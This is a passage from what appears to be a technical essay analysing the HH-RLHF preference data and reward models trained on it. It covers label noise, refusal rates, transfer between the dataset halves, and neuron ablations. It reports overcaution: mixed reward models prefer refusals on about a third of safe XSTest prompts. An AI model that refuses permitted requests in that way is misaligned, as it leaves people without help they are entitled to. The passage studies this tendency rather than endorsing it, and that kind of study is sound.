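The values in the last column were converted rather than measured, assuming that the scores for each type of prompt follow a normal distribution with the same spread and that the two types are equally common. Under these assumptions, recognising the source of 90% of prompts would require an AUROC of about 0.965.

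A model four thousand times smaller thus did as well with ten examples as the large model did with none. These figures are lower bounds on what a supervised learner could extract. A reward model trains on around 42,000 red-team pairs rather than ten prompts, and training can adjust all of its layers, while the detector used a single layer unchanged. The detector with no examples also had a harder task, since a prompt can differ from the assistance prompts in many ways unrelated to harm. A reward model also receives the replies, which contain further clues. These results show that the information is in the text and easy to extract, but they do not prove that a reward model uses it.

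Some of it may have little to do with hostility. If the detector was given whole conversations, as the reward models are, its input included the assistant's earlier turns. It could in some cases have detected the style of the later assistants, which appear almost only in the helpfulness half. Repeating the experiment on opening messages from the base tranche would remove that clue, as well as the tendency of red-team conversations to get worse as they go on.

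Word counts suggest that a good deal of separation would remain. Chehbouni and colleagues ran a topic model, a program that groups texts by the words they share, on each half separately. It found cooking, history and holidays in the helpfulness half, and digital piracy, relationships and alcohol in the red-team half. The only topic in both was the interaction itself, with words such as "human", "assistant" and "help". Among words for social groups, "old", "young" and "American" were more common in helpfulness prompts, and "Muslim" and "Jewish" in red-team prompts. A learner could use such words to tell which half a prompt came from, even though they don't indicate whether a request is harmful.

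A classifier will not separate the two halves of the data perfectly, because some red-teamers had mild ideas of what counts as an attack. When Chehbouni and colleagues sorted the red-team prompts into ten clusters, nine had recognisable themes, such as theft, violence, drugs, privacy and racist language, and they called the tenth "irrelevant". One red-teamer asked what the assistant would write if it were eating alphabet soup. Since food is a typical subject in the helpfulness half, a classifier that relies on vocabulary would probably misplace that prompt, but the error would hardly matter to a user.

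### What wins in the red-team half

The real pairs look quite different from those in the theory section's worked example, which assumed that every pair offers a choice between complying and declining, and that declining wins 80% of the time after red-team prompts.

Chehbouni and colleagues have done the closest audit of winning replies. They read 400 conversations to develop their categories, then sorted a random tenth of the red-team half. Only one researcher judged each conversation, and the team accepted the workers' ideas of what was harmful. They classed 11.8% of winning replies as safety refusals and explanations, 44.5% as failures to perform and 43.7% as harmful.

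The failures included strings of punctuation, requests for more information, and one unfilled template, "<one of the words from the list>". Chehbouni and colleagues call it an "illusion of choice" when even the winning reply was harmful, because the label makes one reply look good although the worker had two bad ones to choose from.

The audit covers winners only, so it cannot give a win rate for declining. It does allow a ceiling. Count any failure to comply as declining, however accidental, and suppose that every such winner beat a reply that complied. Declining then wins 56.3% of the pairs. In the other 43.7%, both replies comply and the rule "pick the one that declines" is no better than a coin toss. The rule would be right in at most

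$$56.3\% + \tfrac{1}{2}\times 43.7\% \approx 78\%$$

of red-team pairs. That is close to the 80% in the example, but only because of very generous assumptions. Many losing replies must have been confused as well, given how often the same assistant produced confused winners. If only refusals and explanations on safety grounds count as declining, the ceiling falls to 56%.

### How often replies refuse

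Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, used OpenAI's language model GPT-4 Turbo to label every reply in all 160,800 training pairs. The labels were mostly yes-or-no features, such as whether the reply was helpful, harmless, eloquent, insulting or a refusal. A refusal meant any "refusal to comply with the human's request". The appendices to an earlier version, *SEAL* (2024), give the totals for both halves together.

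| Feature | Winning replies | Losing replies |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 78.2% | 70.3% |
| Harmless | 94.2% | 89.5% |
| Refusal | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| Breaks somebody's privacy | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Contains an insult | 0.4% | 1.1% |

Refusals are equally common among winners and losers, but refusing could still matter within each half of the data, because opposite tendencies would cancel in the totals. If refusals win more often than they lose after red-team prompts, they must lose more often than they win after assistance prompts, which is the pattern that routing would exploit. The totals can't show whether this pattern exists, but counting refusals separately in each subset would, using the labels GPT-4 Turbo has already produced.

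Even without that count, the totals limit the size of the effect. A rate of 4.8% is about 7,700 winning refusals. The red-team data contains 42,537 pairs, so even if every winning refusal were there, refusals would make up only 18% of its winners. At most 9.6% of all pairs can contain one refusal and one reply that isn't a refusal. If all of those were red-team pairs, they would make up 36% of the red-team data. By GPT-4 Turbo's judgement, then, the worker was not choosing between refusing and not refusing in at least 64% of red-team pairs.

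That judgement is open to question. GPT-4 Turbo called 5.8% of winners harmful, or about 9,300 replies. Even if all of them were in the red-team half, they would make up only 22% of its winners, half the share that Chehbouni and colleagues found in their audit, so the two studies must have used different thresholds. Revel and colleagues relabelled 1% of the data with two smaller language models and found broad agreement on harmlessness, less on helpfulness, and as little as none on eloquence and emotional tone. But agreement among language models does not settle which threshold is right, and human readers who knew they were reading red-team conversations may have been stricter.

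A trained reward model scores refusals higher than these totals might suggest. Revel and colleagues compared two public reward models from the open-source project OpenAssistant. The later model was trained on the same data as the earlier one, plus HH-RLHF. They used a regression to estimate how many points each feature adds to a reply's score with the other features held constant. Being a refusal subtracted 0.12 points in the earlier model and added 0.61 in the later one. The effect of harmlessness rose from −0.85 to +2.09.

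The regression estimates a single effect for refusal across all prompts, so it can't show whether the bonus depends on the kind of request. It also compares refusals with replies that are otherwise equally helpful and harmless, but few real refusals are as helpful as an answer. An unhelpful refusal would lose 1.08 points for its unhelpfulness, more than it would gain for refusing. However, other things being equal, the later model disagreed with the workers more often when the reply they had rejected was a refusal, which is some evidence that it also applies the bonus where workers did not.

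### Which differences between replies predict the winner

Both of these studies began with categories the researchers had chosen, but Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) used a program to find theirs in *What's in My Human Feedback?*. They turned each reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracted one reply's embedding from the other's in each pair. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds its input from a few components, then expressed each difference through 32 features, about four of which were active in a typical pair. A language model described each feature after seeing five pairs in which that feature was strong, and the researchers checked the description on 300 other pairs. They then estimated how each feature affects a reply's chance of winning, holding reply length constant.

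Three of the features they found in HH-RLHF bear on compliance.

| What the reply does | Change in win rate | Share of pairs with the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Engages with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing | −14 points | 9% |
| Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering | −14 points | 23% |
| Gives direct advice instead of asking a clarifying question | +7 points | 24% |

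The feature for violent and illegal requests presumably occurs mostly in the red-team half. If it occurs only there, it covers about a third of that half, which agrees well with the 36% limit derived from the refusal totals. The feature is unlikely to be an artifact of the method, because closely matching features appeared when the researchers repeated the analysis with another embedding model and another random starting point.

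The effect is modest. If the 14 points are the gap between the two replies' win rates, the reply that refuses wins about 57% of the time and the one that engages wins about 43%. These rates apply only to pairs in which one reply refuses and the other engages, whereas the worked example assumed 80% for all pairs.

Deflection may be the better feature for testing whether a reply's chances depend on the prompt. Deflecting makes a reply less likely to win in the data as a whole, and helpfulness pairs make up about three-quarters of the full release. Among the red-team pairs, however, a large share of the winning replies deflect or fail to understand. Apologizing for not following the question could therefore hurt a reply's chances after an assistance prompt but improve them after a red-team prompt. This is a conjecture, because Movva and colleagues estimate one effect for the whole dataset, but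 the audit makes it plausible.

People do not always prefer refusals to hostile requests. On LMArena, a website where members of the public compare replies to their own requests, Movva and colleagues found that refusing lowers the win rate by 31 points, and that the refused requests are often toxic ones that the other reply fulfils. LMArena differs from HH-RLHF in its users, models and instructions, so comparing the two cannot isolate the effect of the objective. But the result suggests that the harmfulness of a request is not enough to explain the preference for refusing.

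### How noisy the labels are

The link between collection and winning behaviour is weak partly because the labels are noisy. Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers agreed with the workers on 63% of about 320 pairs, which leaves a margin of error of roughly five points either way. Agreement across the whole dataset may be a little higher, because their reward model was several points less accurate on this sample than on the full test set.

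Agreement of 63% does not mean that the workers were right 63% of the time. Suppose that each pair has a correct answer, and that researchers and workers each find it with probability $a$, independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$a^2 + (1-a)^2 = 0.63, \qquad a \approx 0.755.$$

On that reading, about a quarter of the labels are wrong, so a behaviour that should win 80% of the time would win only about 65% of the time in the data. If the researchers were always right, the workers would be wrong 37% of the time. Both calculations count honest disagreement about what is helpful or harmful as error.

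Revel and colleagues also found signs of noise. GPT-4 Turbo rated both replies the same for helpfulness and harmlessness in 73% of the pairs, and when the researchers read pairs themselves, they often could not tell the replies apart either. Even after training on the dataset, the OpenAssistant reward model disagreed with the workers' label on 26% of pairs. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the workers on 86% of the pairs where the reward model had agreed with them both before and after that training, but on only 34% of the pairs where it had disagreed with them both times. The two models, which were trained separately, therefore tended to disagree with the same labels. Mistakes by the workers would explain this, but so would a bias shared by the two models.

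### Combining the links

To combine the links, code each variable as +1 or −1. Let $S$ be the collection (+1 for red-team), $\hat S$ the collection that a learner guesses from the prompt, and $B$ the winning behaviour (+1 for declining). If both values of each variable are equally common, the correlation between two of them is the average of their product. A guess that is right 90% of the time has a correlation of $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$ with the true collection. If the expected behaviour wins 80% of the time, its correlation with the collection is $0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$. Because $S^2 = 1$,

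$$E[\hat S B] = E\big[(\hat S S)(S B)\big] = E[\hat S S]\;E[S B] = 0.8 \times 0.6 = 0.48,$$

where the middle step requires the two kinds of error to be independent. A correlation of 0.48 means predicting the winning behaviour correctly 74% of the time. Putting the objective in the chain changes nothing, since its correlation with the collection is 1.

The next table replaces the illustrative figures. For recognition, it uses the 86% accuracy (a correlation of 0.73) implied by the classifier with ten examples. It assumes that assistance pairs mirror red-team pairs, which nobody has established. The audit rows are upper bounds, and the row for Movva and colleagues' feature covers only pairs that contain the contrast.

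| Evidence on winning behaviour | Accuracy if the collection is known | Correlation | Correlation from the prompt | Accuracy from the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 80% | 0.60 | 0.44 | 72% |
| Audit, any failure to comply | at most 78% | 0.56 | 0.41 | 71% |
| Refusing or engaging with violent and illegal requests | 57% | 0.14 | 0.10 | 55% |
| Audit, safety refusals only | at most 56% | 0.12 | 0.09 | 54% |

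These win rates come from the recorded labels, so they already include the effect of noise and need no further discount.

The link from collection to winning behaviour is clearly the weakest. Recognising the collection perfectly would raise accuracy from 72% to 80% in the first row and from 55% to 57% in the third. A better prompt classifier would hardly help if winning and losing replies so seldom differ in whether they comply.

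The least safe assumption in the calculation is that misreading a prompt's type is independent of the winning reply being an exception to the usual behaviour for that type. Red-team prompts that look like ordinary requests are often harmless, and after a harmless prompt there is no reason for a refusal to win. The learner misclassifies the alphabet-soup question as an assistance prompt, predicts that a straightforward answer will win, and may well be right. When the two kinds of error coincide like this, they cancel out. In the worked example, if every unrecognised prompt were also an exception, accuracy would be 90%, not 74%. If the two kinds of error never coincided, it would be 70%. The product of the correlations therefore probably underestimates how well the *apparent* type of a prompt predicts the winner.

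Movva and colleagues also provide a check that does not depend on the chain. They predicted the winner of each HH-RLHF pair from the embeddings of the replies alone and reached an AUC (the same measure as AUROC) of 0.647. Adding the prompt's embedding as a separate input barely changed the AUC (0.645), as expected, since both replies share the prompt and its term cancels out of the comparison. When they let the prompt change how much each feature of the reply counts, the AUC rose to 0.674. This gain was larger than the average gain from such interactions across the study's seven datasets, which was only 0.009.

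Some of that gain may not come from routing, because interactions also capture ordinary matters such as whether a reply stays on topic. The prompt's effect could also be much larger than the gain suggests. A reward model that the researchers trained on the same data, starting from a language model with three billion parameters, reached 0.789, compared with 0.647 for the linear formula. A larger prompt effect could explain part of that difference, as could anything else that a trained language model detects and a linear formula misses. Training a separate reward model on each half of the data and testing it on the other half shows more directly how far the preferences conflict.

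## Reward models trained on one half, the other half, or both

Bai and colleagues trained reward models on each half alone and on mixtures of the two. Every training set had 42,000 pairs, the number of red-team comparisons available, and the share of helpfulness pairs ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%. They repeated this at seven model sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and tested the models on held-out pairs from both halves.

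Models trained on one half alone did far worse than chance on the other half. A model that had learned nothing relevant would get about 50% of those pairs right. To do much worse, a model has to detect a real difference between the replies and regularly favour the wrong one.

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its language models, gives figures for SteamSHP-XL, a public reward model built to predict which reply people find more helpful. It picked the preferred reply in 66.8% of Anthropic's helpfulness pairs and 34.2% of Anthropic's harmlessness pairs. Reversing its choices on the harmlessness pairs would have given 65.8%, so its choices were about as informative there as on the helpfulness pairs, but they usually favored the rejected reply.

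Refusals alone probably can't explain a score that low. By GPT-4 Turbo's labels, at most 36% of red-team pairs compare a refusal with a non-refusal, and Movva and colleagues' estimate suggests that the refusal is preferred in about 57% of those pairs. A model that always chose the non-refusal in those pairs and guessed on all others would still score about 47%. The confused and evasive replies that were often preferred in the red-team half are a likely source of the remaining shortfall, since a model trained to predict helpfulness should score them low.

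Large models' average accuracy across the two tests rose steeply as soon as the training mixture contained some data from each half, and then stayed nearly flat. Small models improved more gradually and had a clearer peak in the middle of the mixture range. Meta's safety reward model, trained on 90% safety data and 10% helpfulness data, scored 74.7% on Anthropic's harmlessness pairs and 55.4% on its helpfulness pairs. Meta's helpfulness reward model, trained on a more even mixture, scored 71.0% on the harmlessness pairs and 72.0% on the helpfulness pairs.

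Combining two datasets does not always cause a conflict. Bai and colleagues also combined their data with comparisons of summaries, which have very different prompts, and large models trained on the mixture did as well on each task as models trained on that task alone. The two halves of HH-RLHF conflict because they reward opposite things in a reply.

### Classify first, then score

Bai and colleagues conjectured that a reward model first classifies the data and then scores the reply. They also suggested that larger models are better at distinguishing reasonable requests from harmful ones. Together, these ideas would explain why larger models handle the mixture better.

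A second experiment fits this idea. Instead of changing the mixture, the researchers multiplied the loss on harmlessness pairs by a weight $\lambda$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{helpfulness}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{harmlessness}}.$$

Raising $\lambda$ from 1 to 10 reduced accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% for the model with 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5% for the model with 52 billion.

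The worked example from the theory section shows why recognising the prompt would protect a model. There, complying wins 80% of assistance pairs and 20% of red-team pairs. Let $p$ be the probability, given the text of a prompt, that it is an assistance prompt. The weighted loss favours complying when

$$0.8p + 0.2\lambda(1-p) > 0.2p + 0.8\lambda(1-p), \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad \frac{p}{1-p} > \lambda.$$

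With $\lambda = 1$, complying gets the higher score when the prompt is more likely than not to be an assistance prompt. With $\lambda = 10$, the odds must be better than ten to one, or $p$ above 91%. A model that was 90% sure a recipe question was an assistance prompt would therefore favour complying at $\lambda = 1$ but refusing at $\lambda = 10$. If the conjecture is right, the large model's small loss means that it was seriously unsure about only a few assistance prompts.

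The experiment doesn't prove the conjecture, because a model could get the same result without classifying prompts. It could score how useful a reply is and subtract a large penalty if the reply contains something harmful. Harmful replies to ordinary requests are rare, so the penalty would seldom apply to helpfulness pairs, and increasing it would have little effect on how the model scores them. Larger models may simply be better at judging replies.

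Meta's researchers saw the same difficulty. A single reward model, they wrote, must learn to "distinguish adversarial prompts from safe ones" as well as choose the better reply. They trained separate models for safety and helpfulness, with scores $R_s$ and $R_h$, and wrote the switch by hand. For a prompt $x$ and reply $y$, the combined score is

$$R(x,y) = \begin{cases} R_s(x,y) & \text{if } x \text{ has a safety tag or } R_s(x,y) < 0.15,\\ R_h(x,y) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

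The tag marks prompts that might draw an unsafe reply, so it routes by prompt type. The threshold adds a check on the reply, so a harmful answer to a polite, untagged request for something dangerous can still get a low safety score and trigger the switch. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the replies below the threshold were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55% of the unsafe replies.

*Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) describes a later system with a similar switch. A moderation service scores replies to harmful prompts, and a general reward model scores replies to harmless ones. This gave a better balance of safety and refusals than using the general reward model for every prompt. The result favours explicit routing, but some of the gain may come from adding a second source of safety judgements.

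### What below-chance transfer leaves open

When a model trained on assistance prompts fails on red-team pairs, both the prompts and the objective have changed, so either could be the cause.

In the worked example, a model trained only on helpfulness pairs learns a margin of +1.39 for complying. If it applies this margin to red-team prompts, it will always choose the complying reply and be right in 20% of pairs, whichever of the two causes explains the reversal. Accuracy far below chance therefore shows only that the combined effect of the two causes is strongly negative, which was already clear from the original labels.

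The result is good evidence that the two *datasets* pull a reward model in opposite directions. Bai and colleagues took it as evidence that helpfulness and harmlessness are "anti-correlated objectives", but testing the objectives themselves would require someone to judge the same red-team pairs for helpfulness. On those new labels, the helpfulness-trained model would get 80% of the pairs right if only the objective mattered, and still only 20% if only the prompt did.

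*Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023) trained a model on only red-team questions to predict how harmful a reply is, and the model rated replies to benign instructions as harmful. A conflict with helpfulness cannot explain this error, because the model was judging only harm. The paper attributes the error to the lack of benign prompts in the training data. After helpfulness examples from the OpenAssistant dataset were added, the model rated the benign replies as harmless. At least some failures of models trained on one half and tested on the other may therefore come from unfamiliar prompts.

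### Safe prompts that look unsafe

A better test for routing keeps the wording of prompts similar while changing whether the request is harmful. XSTest, published by Paul Röttger and colleagues in 2024, does this. *RewardAnything* (2025) describes it as 250 safe prompts in ten categories and 200 matched unsafe ones. *CourtGuard* (2026) gives the example of a safe prompt about how to "kill a process", meaning to stop a computer program.

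*RewardBench* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, turns XSTest into preference pairs, each with one reply that complies and one that refuses. The correct choice is the complying reply in 250 pairs with safe prompts and the refusal in 154 pairs with unsafe prompts.

Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, used these pairs to compare 54 small reward models. They started from six language models, three from the GPT-2 and three from the SmolLM2 family, the largest with 1.7 billion parameters. They trained each language model on the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF, on the harmlessness half, and on both, using three random seeds for each combination of model and training set.

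| Training data | Correct on safe prompts | Correct on unsafe prompts | Complying scores higher on unsafe prompts | Difference in complying, safe minus unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 91.4% | 11.5% | 88.5% | 3 points |
| Harmlessness only | 5.8% | 98.7% | 1.3% | 4 points |
| Both | 63.9% | 86.1% | 13.9% | 50 points |

The last two columns follow from the reported accuracies. Helpfulness-only models nearly always score complying higher, and harmlessness-only models nearly always score refusing higher, whether the prompt is safe or unsafe. Models trained on both halves score complying higher for 64% of safe prompts and 14% of unsafe ones. This difference is the clearest behavioural evidence that training on the combined data produces routing.

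It also rules out the simplest kind of routing, in which a model looks only for words like "kill". Such a model would treat the safe and unsafe prompts alike, and the difference would be close to zero. But a model may still rely on other words. "Process" suggests computing, and a model could learn that computing questions belong to the helpfulness half without understanding what makes a request harmful.

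The replies to the two prompts also differ. A reply that complies with an unsafe prompt usually contains something harmful, whereas instructions for stopping a program do not, so a reward model that penalised harmful replies would also score the two replies differently. A test could place the same two replies, such as a plain offer to help and a plain refusal, after both prompts in a matched pair. If which reply scored higher still depended on the prompt, the prompt must have caused the change.

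### How much the wording still counts

Tanwar and Atanasova's results on other refusal tests suggest that surface features remain important. The next table gives the share of pairs in which the refusal scored higher. The last column places the mixed models on a scale from 0 (the helpfulness-only models) to 100 (the harmlessness-only models).

| Prompts | Helpfulness only | Harmlessness only | Both | Position of mixed models |
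|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest, unsafe | 11.5% | 98.7% | 86.1% | 86 |
| Offensive requests | 18.7% | 99.0% | 87.0% | 85 |
| Dangerous requests | 0.2% | 95.8% | 41.6% | 43 |
| XSTest, safe | 8.6% | 94.2% | 36.1% | 32 |
| Do Not Answer | 11.2% | 88.7% | 31.2% | 26 |

The models trained on both halves favoured refusing less often on Do Not Answer, a collection of questions that an assistant should refuse, than on the safe XSTest prompts, which only sound alarming. They did much better on offensive requests, perhaps because so many red-teamers tried to provoke insults and racist language. A model that mainly recognised requests resembling the red-team half would produce this pattern. This explanation isn't certain, because the replies also vary between tests, and a detailed harmful answer may be harder to reject than a clumsy one.

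Size makes a difference too. The next table sets the models' accuracy on held-out HH-RLHF pairs beside their XSTest results.

| Starting model | Helpfulness-only model on helpfulness pairs | Harmlessness-only model on harmlessness pairs | Mixed model on both | Mixed model, XSTest safe | Mixed model, XSTest unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2, 135 million | 70.3% | 70.6% | 64.4% | 66.1% | 69.7% |
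| SmolLM2, 360 million | 72.8% | 72.3% | 68.5% | 67.3% | 89.6% |
| SmolLM2, 1.7 billion | 74.5% | 73.8% | 73.2% | 68.1% | 98.1% |
| GPT-2 small | 69.2% | 70.3% | 64.9% | 62.5% | 80.5% |
| GPT-2 medium | 71.3% | 72.0% | 68.2% | 59.6% | 90.5% |
| GPT-2 large | 69.1% | 72.1% | 64.7% | 59.7% | 88.1% |

As the SmolLM2 models get larger, the drop in score from combining the halves shrinks from about 6 points to about 1, much as Bai and colleagues would have predicted. GPT-2 large doesn't fit this pattern, but its results from training on both halves also varied the most between seeds. Nearly all the improvement on XSTest came from unsafe prompts, and the largest SmolLM2 model still preferred refusals for about a third of the safe prompts.

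The classify-first conjecture can be put in numbers here. Suppose a mixed model consists of two specialists and a switch that picks the right one with probability $q$. If the right specialist has accuracy $s$ and the wrong one $w$, the mixed accuracy is

$$A = qs + (1-q)w.$$

If $w = 35\%$, roughly SteamSHP-XL's score on harmlessness pairs, the smallest SmolLM2 model would need to choose correctly for about 83% of prompts and the largest for about 97%. These figures are believable, since ten red-team examples were enough for about 86% in Bai and colleagues' prompt-detection experiment. They don't establish that a switch exists, because a small model might also lose accuracy by having too little capacity for two tasks, and the wrong specialist may do fairly well on prompts that look like the other type.

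Tanwar and Atanasova also measured "retention", the share of test items that the mixed model got right among those that at least one specialist got right. It averaged 62% on harmlessness tests and 57% on helpfulness tests, and they concluded that joint training loses much of what the specialists learned. But retention is a very demanding measure. When one specialist nearly always complies and the other nearly always refuses, one of them will be right whatever the correct answer is, so retention is almost the same as the mixed model's accuracy. On Do Not Answer, for example, retention was 33% and accuracy was 31%.

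Harmlessness-only models do better on some adversarial tests of helpfulness, but this finding calls for similar caution. LLMBar, one such test, pairs a reply that follows the instruction with one that looks better but misses the point. The harmlessness-only models got between 64% and 74% of the adversarial pairs right, and the helpfulness-only models between 21% and 41%. Tanwar and Atanasova say harmlessness training makes models more robust to misleading replies. But on two standard sets from another benchmark, AlpacaEval, the harmlessness-only models chose the better reply only 16% and 18% of the time. Perhaps they just score impressive-looking replies low, whether or not those replies are good, which would explain both results.

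### Larger reward models and the −0.57 correlation

Some larger public reward models favour refusals of harmful requests without favouring refusals of harmless ones. In *RewardBench*, Starling-RM-34B correctly preferred compliance on 93.6% of the safe XSTest prompts and refusal on 97.4% of the unsafe ones. Qwen1.5-14B-Chat leaned towards refusing, scoring 41.6% on safe prompts and 80.5% on unsafe ones. UltraRM-13B leaned towards complying, scoring 94.8% and 66.2%.

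RewardBench places UltraRM among the models that tend to comply with everything. Yet UltraRM favoured complying 61 points more often after safe prompts than after unsafe ones, compared with 50 points for the small mixed models. A model can therefore lean strongly towards complying and still favour it less when the prompt is unsafe. These public models differ in size, training data and method, so the comparison can't show which of those increased the difference.

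*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), another benchmark, reports a correlation of −0.57 between the helpfulness and harmlessness rankings of ten reward models, the ones with the best overall results among the nineteen tested. The figure doesn't describe the relation between helpfulness and harmlessness in individual replies.

Selecting the top ten also affects the sign of the correlation. Across all nineteen models, the rank correlation calculated from the published scores is positive, at about +0.69 when models choose between two replies and +0.55 when they must pick the best of several. Better reward models tend to be better at both tasks. But a model that is mediocre at one can reach the top ten only by being very good at the other, and this selection alone can create a negative correlation. With ten unselected models and no real relation between the tasks, a correlation at least as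 strong as the top ten's, in either direction, would occur about one time in twelve.

Zhou and colleagues also judged help-seeking prompts for helpfulness and red-team prompts for harmlessness, so RMB links prompt type to objective as HH-RLHF does. Its harmlessness labels conflict less with helpfulness, though, because when two replies were equally harmless, the one offering more guidance got the higher score. Many of the nineteen models were general chat models such as GPT-4o, which received written instructions for each objective, so they did not have to infer it from the prompt.

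### Neurons that are active on each half

Tanwar and Atanasova also examined individual neurons in their reward models, defining a neuron as the unit that produces a single activation in a feed-forward layer. They ran the helpfulness-only model on conversations from the helpfulness half, averaged each neuron's activation, and called the top 10% "helpfulness" neurons. They found "harmlessness" neurons in the same way, using the harmlessness-only model and the harmlessness half.

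They then ablated these neurons by setting their activations to zero. In the harmlessness-only models, ablating the harmlessness neurons lowered accuracy on harmlessness tests by 12 points on average and slightly raised it on helpfulness tests. In the helpfulness-only models, ablating the helpfulness neurons lowered accuracy on helpfulness tests by 7 points and raised it on harmlessness tests by about 5. Ablating randomly chosen neurons had less effect on held-out HH-RLHF pairs, so the selected neurons do affect the scores.

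It is less clear whether each set actively suppresses the other objective, as Tanwar and Atanasova argue. On XSTest, ablation changed the harmlessness-only models' accuracy from 98.7% to 71.2% on unsafe prompts and from 5.8% to 32.8% on safe ones. Both results moved towards 50%, as they would have if the damage had simply made the scores noisier, because more random choices raise the accuracy of a model that is nearly always wrong. Both before and after ablation, the models preferred compliance only about 4 points more often on safe prompts than on unsafe ones.

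In the mixed models, that difference fell from 50 points to 13. They still favoured complying after 61% of safe prompts, but favoured refusing after only 52% of unsafe ones. The most active neurons in a mixed model therefore seem important for treating safe and unsafe prompts differently.

The two specialist sets shared many neurons. The number of shared neurons divided by the number in either set was about 50%, compared with 30% for random sets with the same number of neurons in each layer. But both specialists began as the same pretrained language model, and some neurons may have been highly active on almost any text before reward training. The random baseline does not account for that source of overlap, but a baseline using the original model's most active neurons on the same two sets of texts would.

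Ablating the shared neurons in the mixed models lowered scores by 10.0 points on harmlessness tests and 4.4 on helpfulness tests. Ablating neurons that belonged to only one specialist set lowered scores by at most 1.2 points on either kind of test. With 50% overlap, the shared group is about twice as large as each of the other two groups, but this difference is far too small to explain the result.

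Tanwar and Atanasova used activation patching to find out what the shared neurons do. They replaced these neurons' activations in a mixed model with those from one of the specialists and recorded whether test accuracy rose or fell. They scored each test +1 if patching from the two specialists changed accuracy in the same direction, −1 if in opposite directions, and 0 if neither had an effect.

| Neurons patched | Harmlessness tests | Helpfulness tests |
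|---|---|---|
| Shared | −0.50 | −0.04 |
| Random comparison for shared | +0.38 | +0.09 |
| In one specialist set only | +0.38 | +0.03 |
| Random comparison for one set only | 0.00 | +0.02 |

Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that the shared neurons hold incompatible information about the two objectives. The harmlessness tests show opposite effects, but the helpfulness tests show almost none. One would also expect opposite effects from copying influential activations out of models that make opposite choices. The selected neurons lie mostly in the late layers, close to the final score, so patching may carry over part of a specialist model's score for a reply without revealing how the model computed it.

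The neuron selection raises a further doubt because it repeats the confound in the data. The researchers took the helpfulness neurons from a helpfulness-trained model processing assistance conversations, and the harmlessness neurons from a harmlessness-trained model processing red-team conversations. A neuron that responds to mentions of theft or drugs, or to insults, could therefore enter the harmlessness set even if it had nothing to do with judging which reply is less harmful.

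The selection also doesn't depend on which reply won. When Tanwar and Atanasova compared activations for the winning and losing replies, the typical differences were only a few thousandths. They took this to mean that mostly the same neurons process both replies. It also means that a neuron's average activation mainly reflects what the two texts have in common, including the whole prompt. Small differences can still decide a score if later weights amplify them. It is also hard to judge how small a few thousandths is without knowing the typical difference between the two halves of the data.

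These neurons may therefore encode prompt type, objective, or both. Running both specialist models on the same conversations would remove the difference in texts, and selecting neurons by how differently they respond to preferred and rejected responses would yield neurons more closely related to the preference judgement. Even then, each model would have been trained for its objective on only one type of prompt. Fully separating prompt type from objective requires reward models trained on red-team prompts with helpfulness labels and assistance prompts with harmlessness labels.

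## Experiments that change which objective labels which prompt

Siththaranjan and colleagues found that models trained on the original labels could infer the objective from the prompt. In 2023, they created the missing combinations of prompt type and objective by having GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the pairs by the opposite objective. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar later used the new labels to vary the correlation between prompt type and objective.

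### How GPT-3.5 relabelled the pairs

Siththaranjan and colleagues wrote a set of instructions for each objective, based on those Anthropic had given its workers. GPT-3.5 received the conversation and the two replies, marked A and B, then explained its reasoning before giving its choice as a single letter. For harmlessness, it picked the *more* harmful reply, and the researchers reversed the answer, as Anthropic had done with its red-teamers' picks.

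Relabelling a random half produces an even split between the objectives, whatever the original mixture. If a share $h$ of the pairs began with helpfulness labels, half of those keep them, and half of the remaining pairs gain them:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}h + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-h) = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

A red-team prompt, like any other prompt, is now as likely to have a helpfulness label as a harmlessness label, so ρ falls from 1.0 to 0.5.

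When GPT-3.5 judged pairs by the same objective as the original worker, it agreed with the worker 63% of the time. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that Anthropic's own researchers had agreed with the workers about as often. If GPT-3.5's mistakes are independent of the workers', the earlier calculation applies, and about a quarter of GPT-3.5's labels are wrong. But this check covers only consistent pairs, because only those have human labels to compare. The 63% is therefore only indirect evidence about the quality of GPT-3.5's labels for inconsistent pairs, which the experiment depends on.

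The instructions also define the two objectives slightly differently from Anthropic's. GPT-3.5's helpfulness instructions leave out the polite refusals that Anthropic's guide called for. They describe a helpful reply as a thoughtful and honest attempt to help, without invented facts, idle chatter or promises to "look something up". As written, this is a purer standard of helpfulness for judging replies to red-team prompts, but GPT-3.5 had its own safety training and may have been reluctant to call a dangerous answer the more helpful one.

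The harmfulness instructions list replies that are "inappropriate and unhelpful" among their examples of harm. This matters most on assistance prompts, such as a question about how to make an omelet, where usually neither reply is harmful but GPT-3.5 still has to choose one as the more harmful. It may well choose the less useful reply, and the reversed label then favours the more useful one. Harmlessness labels on assistance prompts could therefore partly measure helpfulness.

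### Giving each reply a range of scores

An ordinary reward model can represent uncertainty about a comparison only by giving the two replies similar scores. Tanwar and Atanasova saw something like this in their models trained on both original halves. Even when these models picked the right reply, their scores were closer to zero than those of the models trained on one half. But similar scores can mean that two replies are equally good by every standard, or that one is much better by one standard and much worse by another.

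Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning (DPL) to tell these cases apart. A DPL model gives each reply a distribution of possible scores, meant to represent how its value varies with the hidden context. In the "mean-and-variance" version, the model outputs an average $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each reply and treats the score as normally distributed. When raters prefer reply $a$ to reply $b$, the pair adds

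$$-\log \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2}}\right)$$

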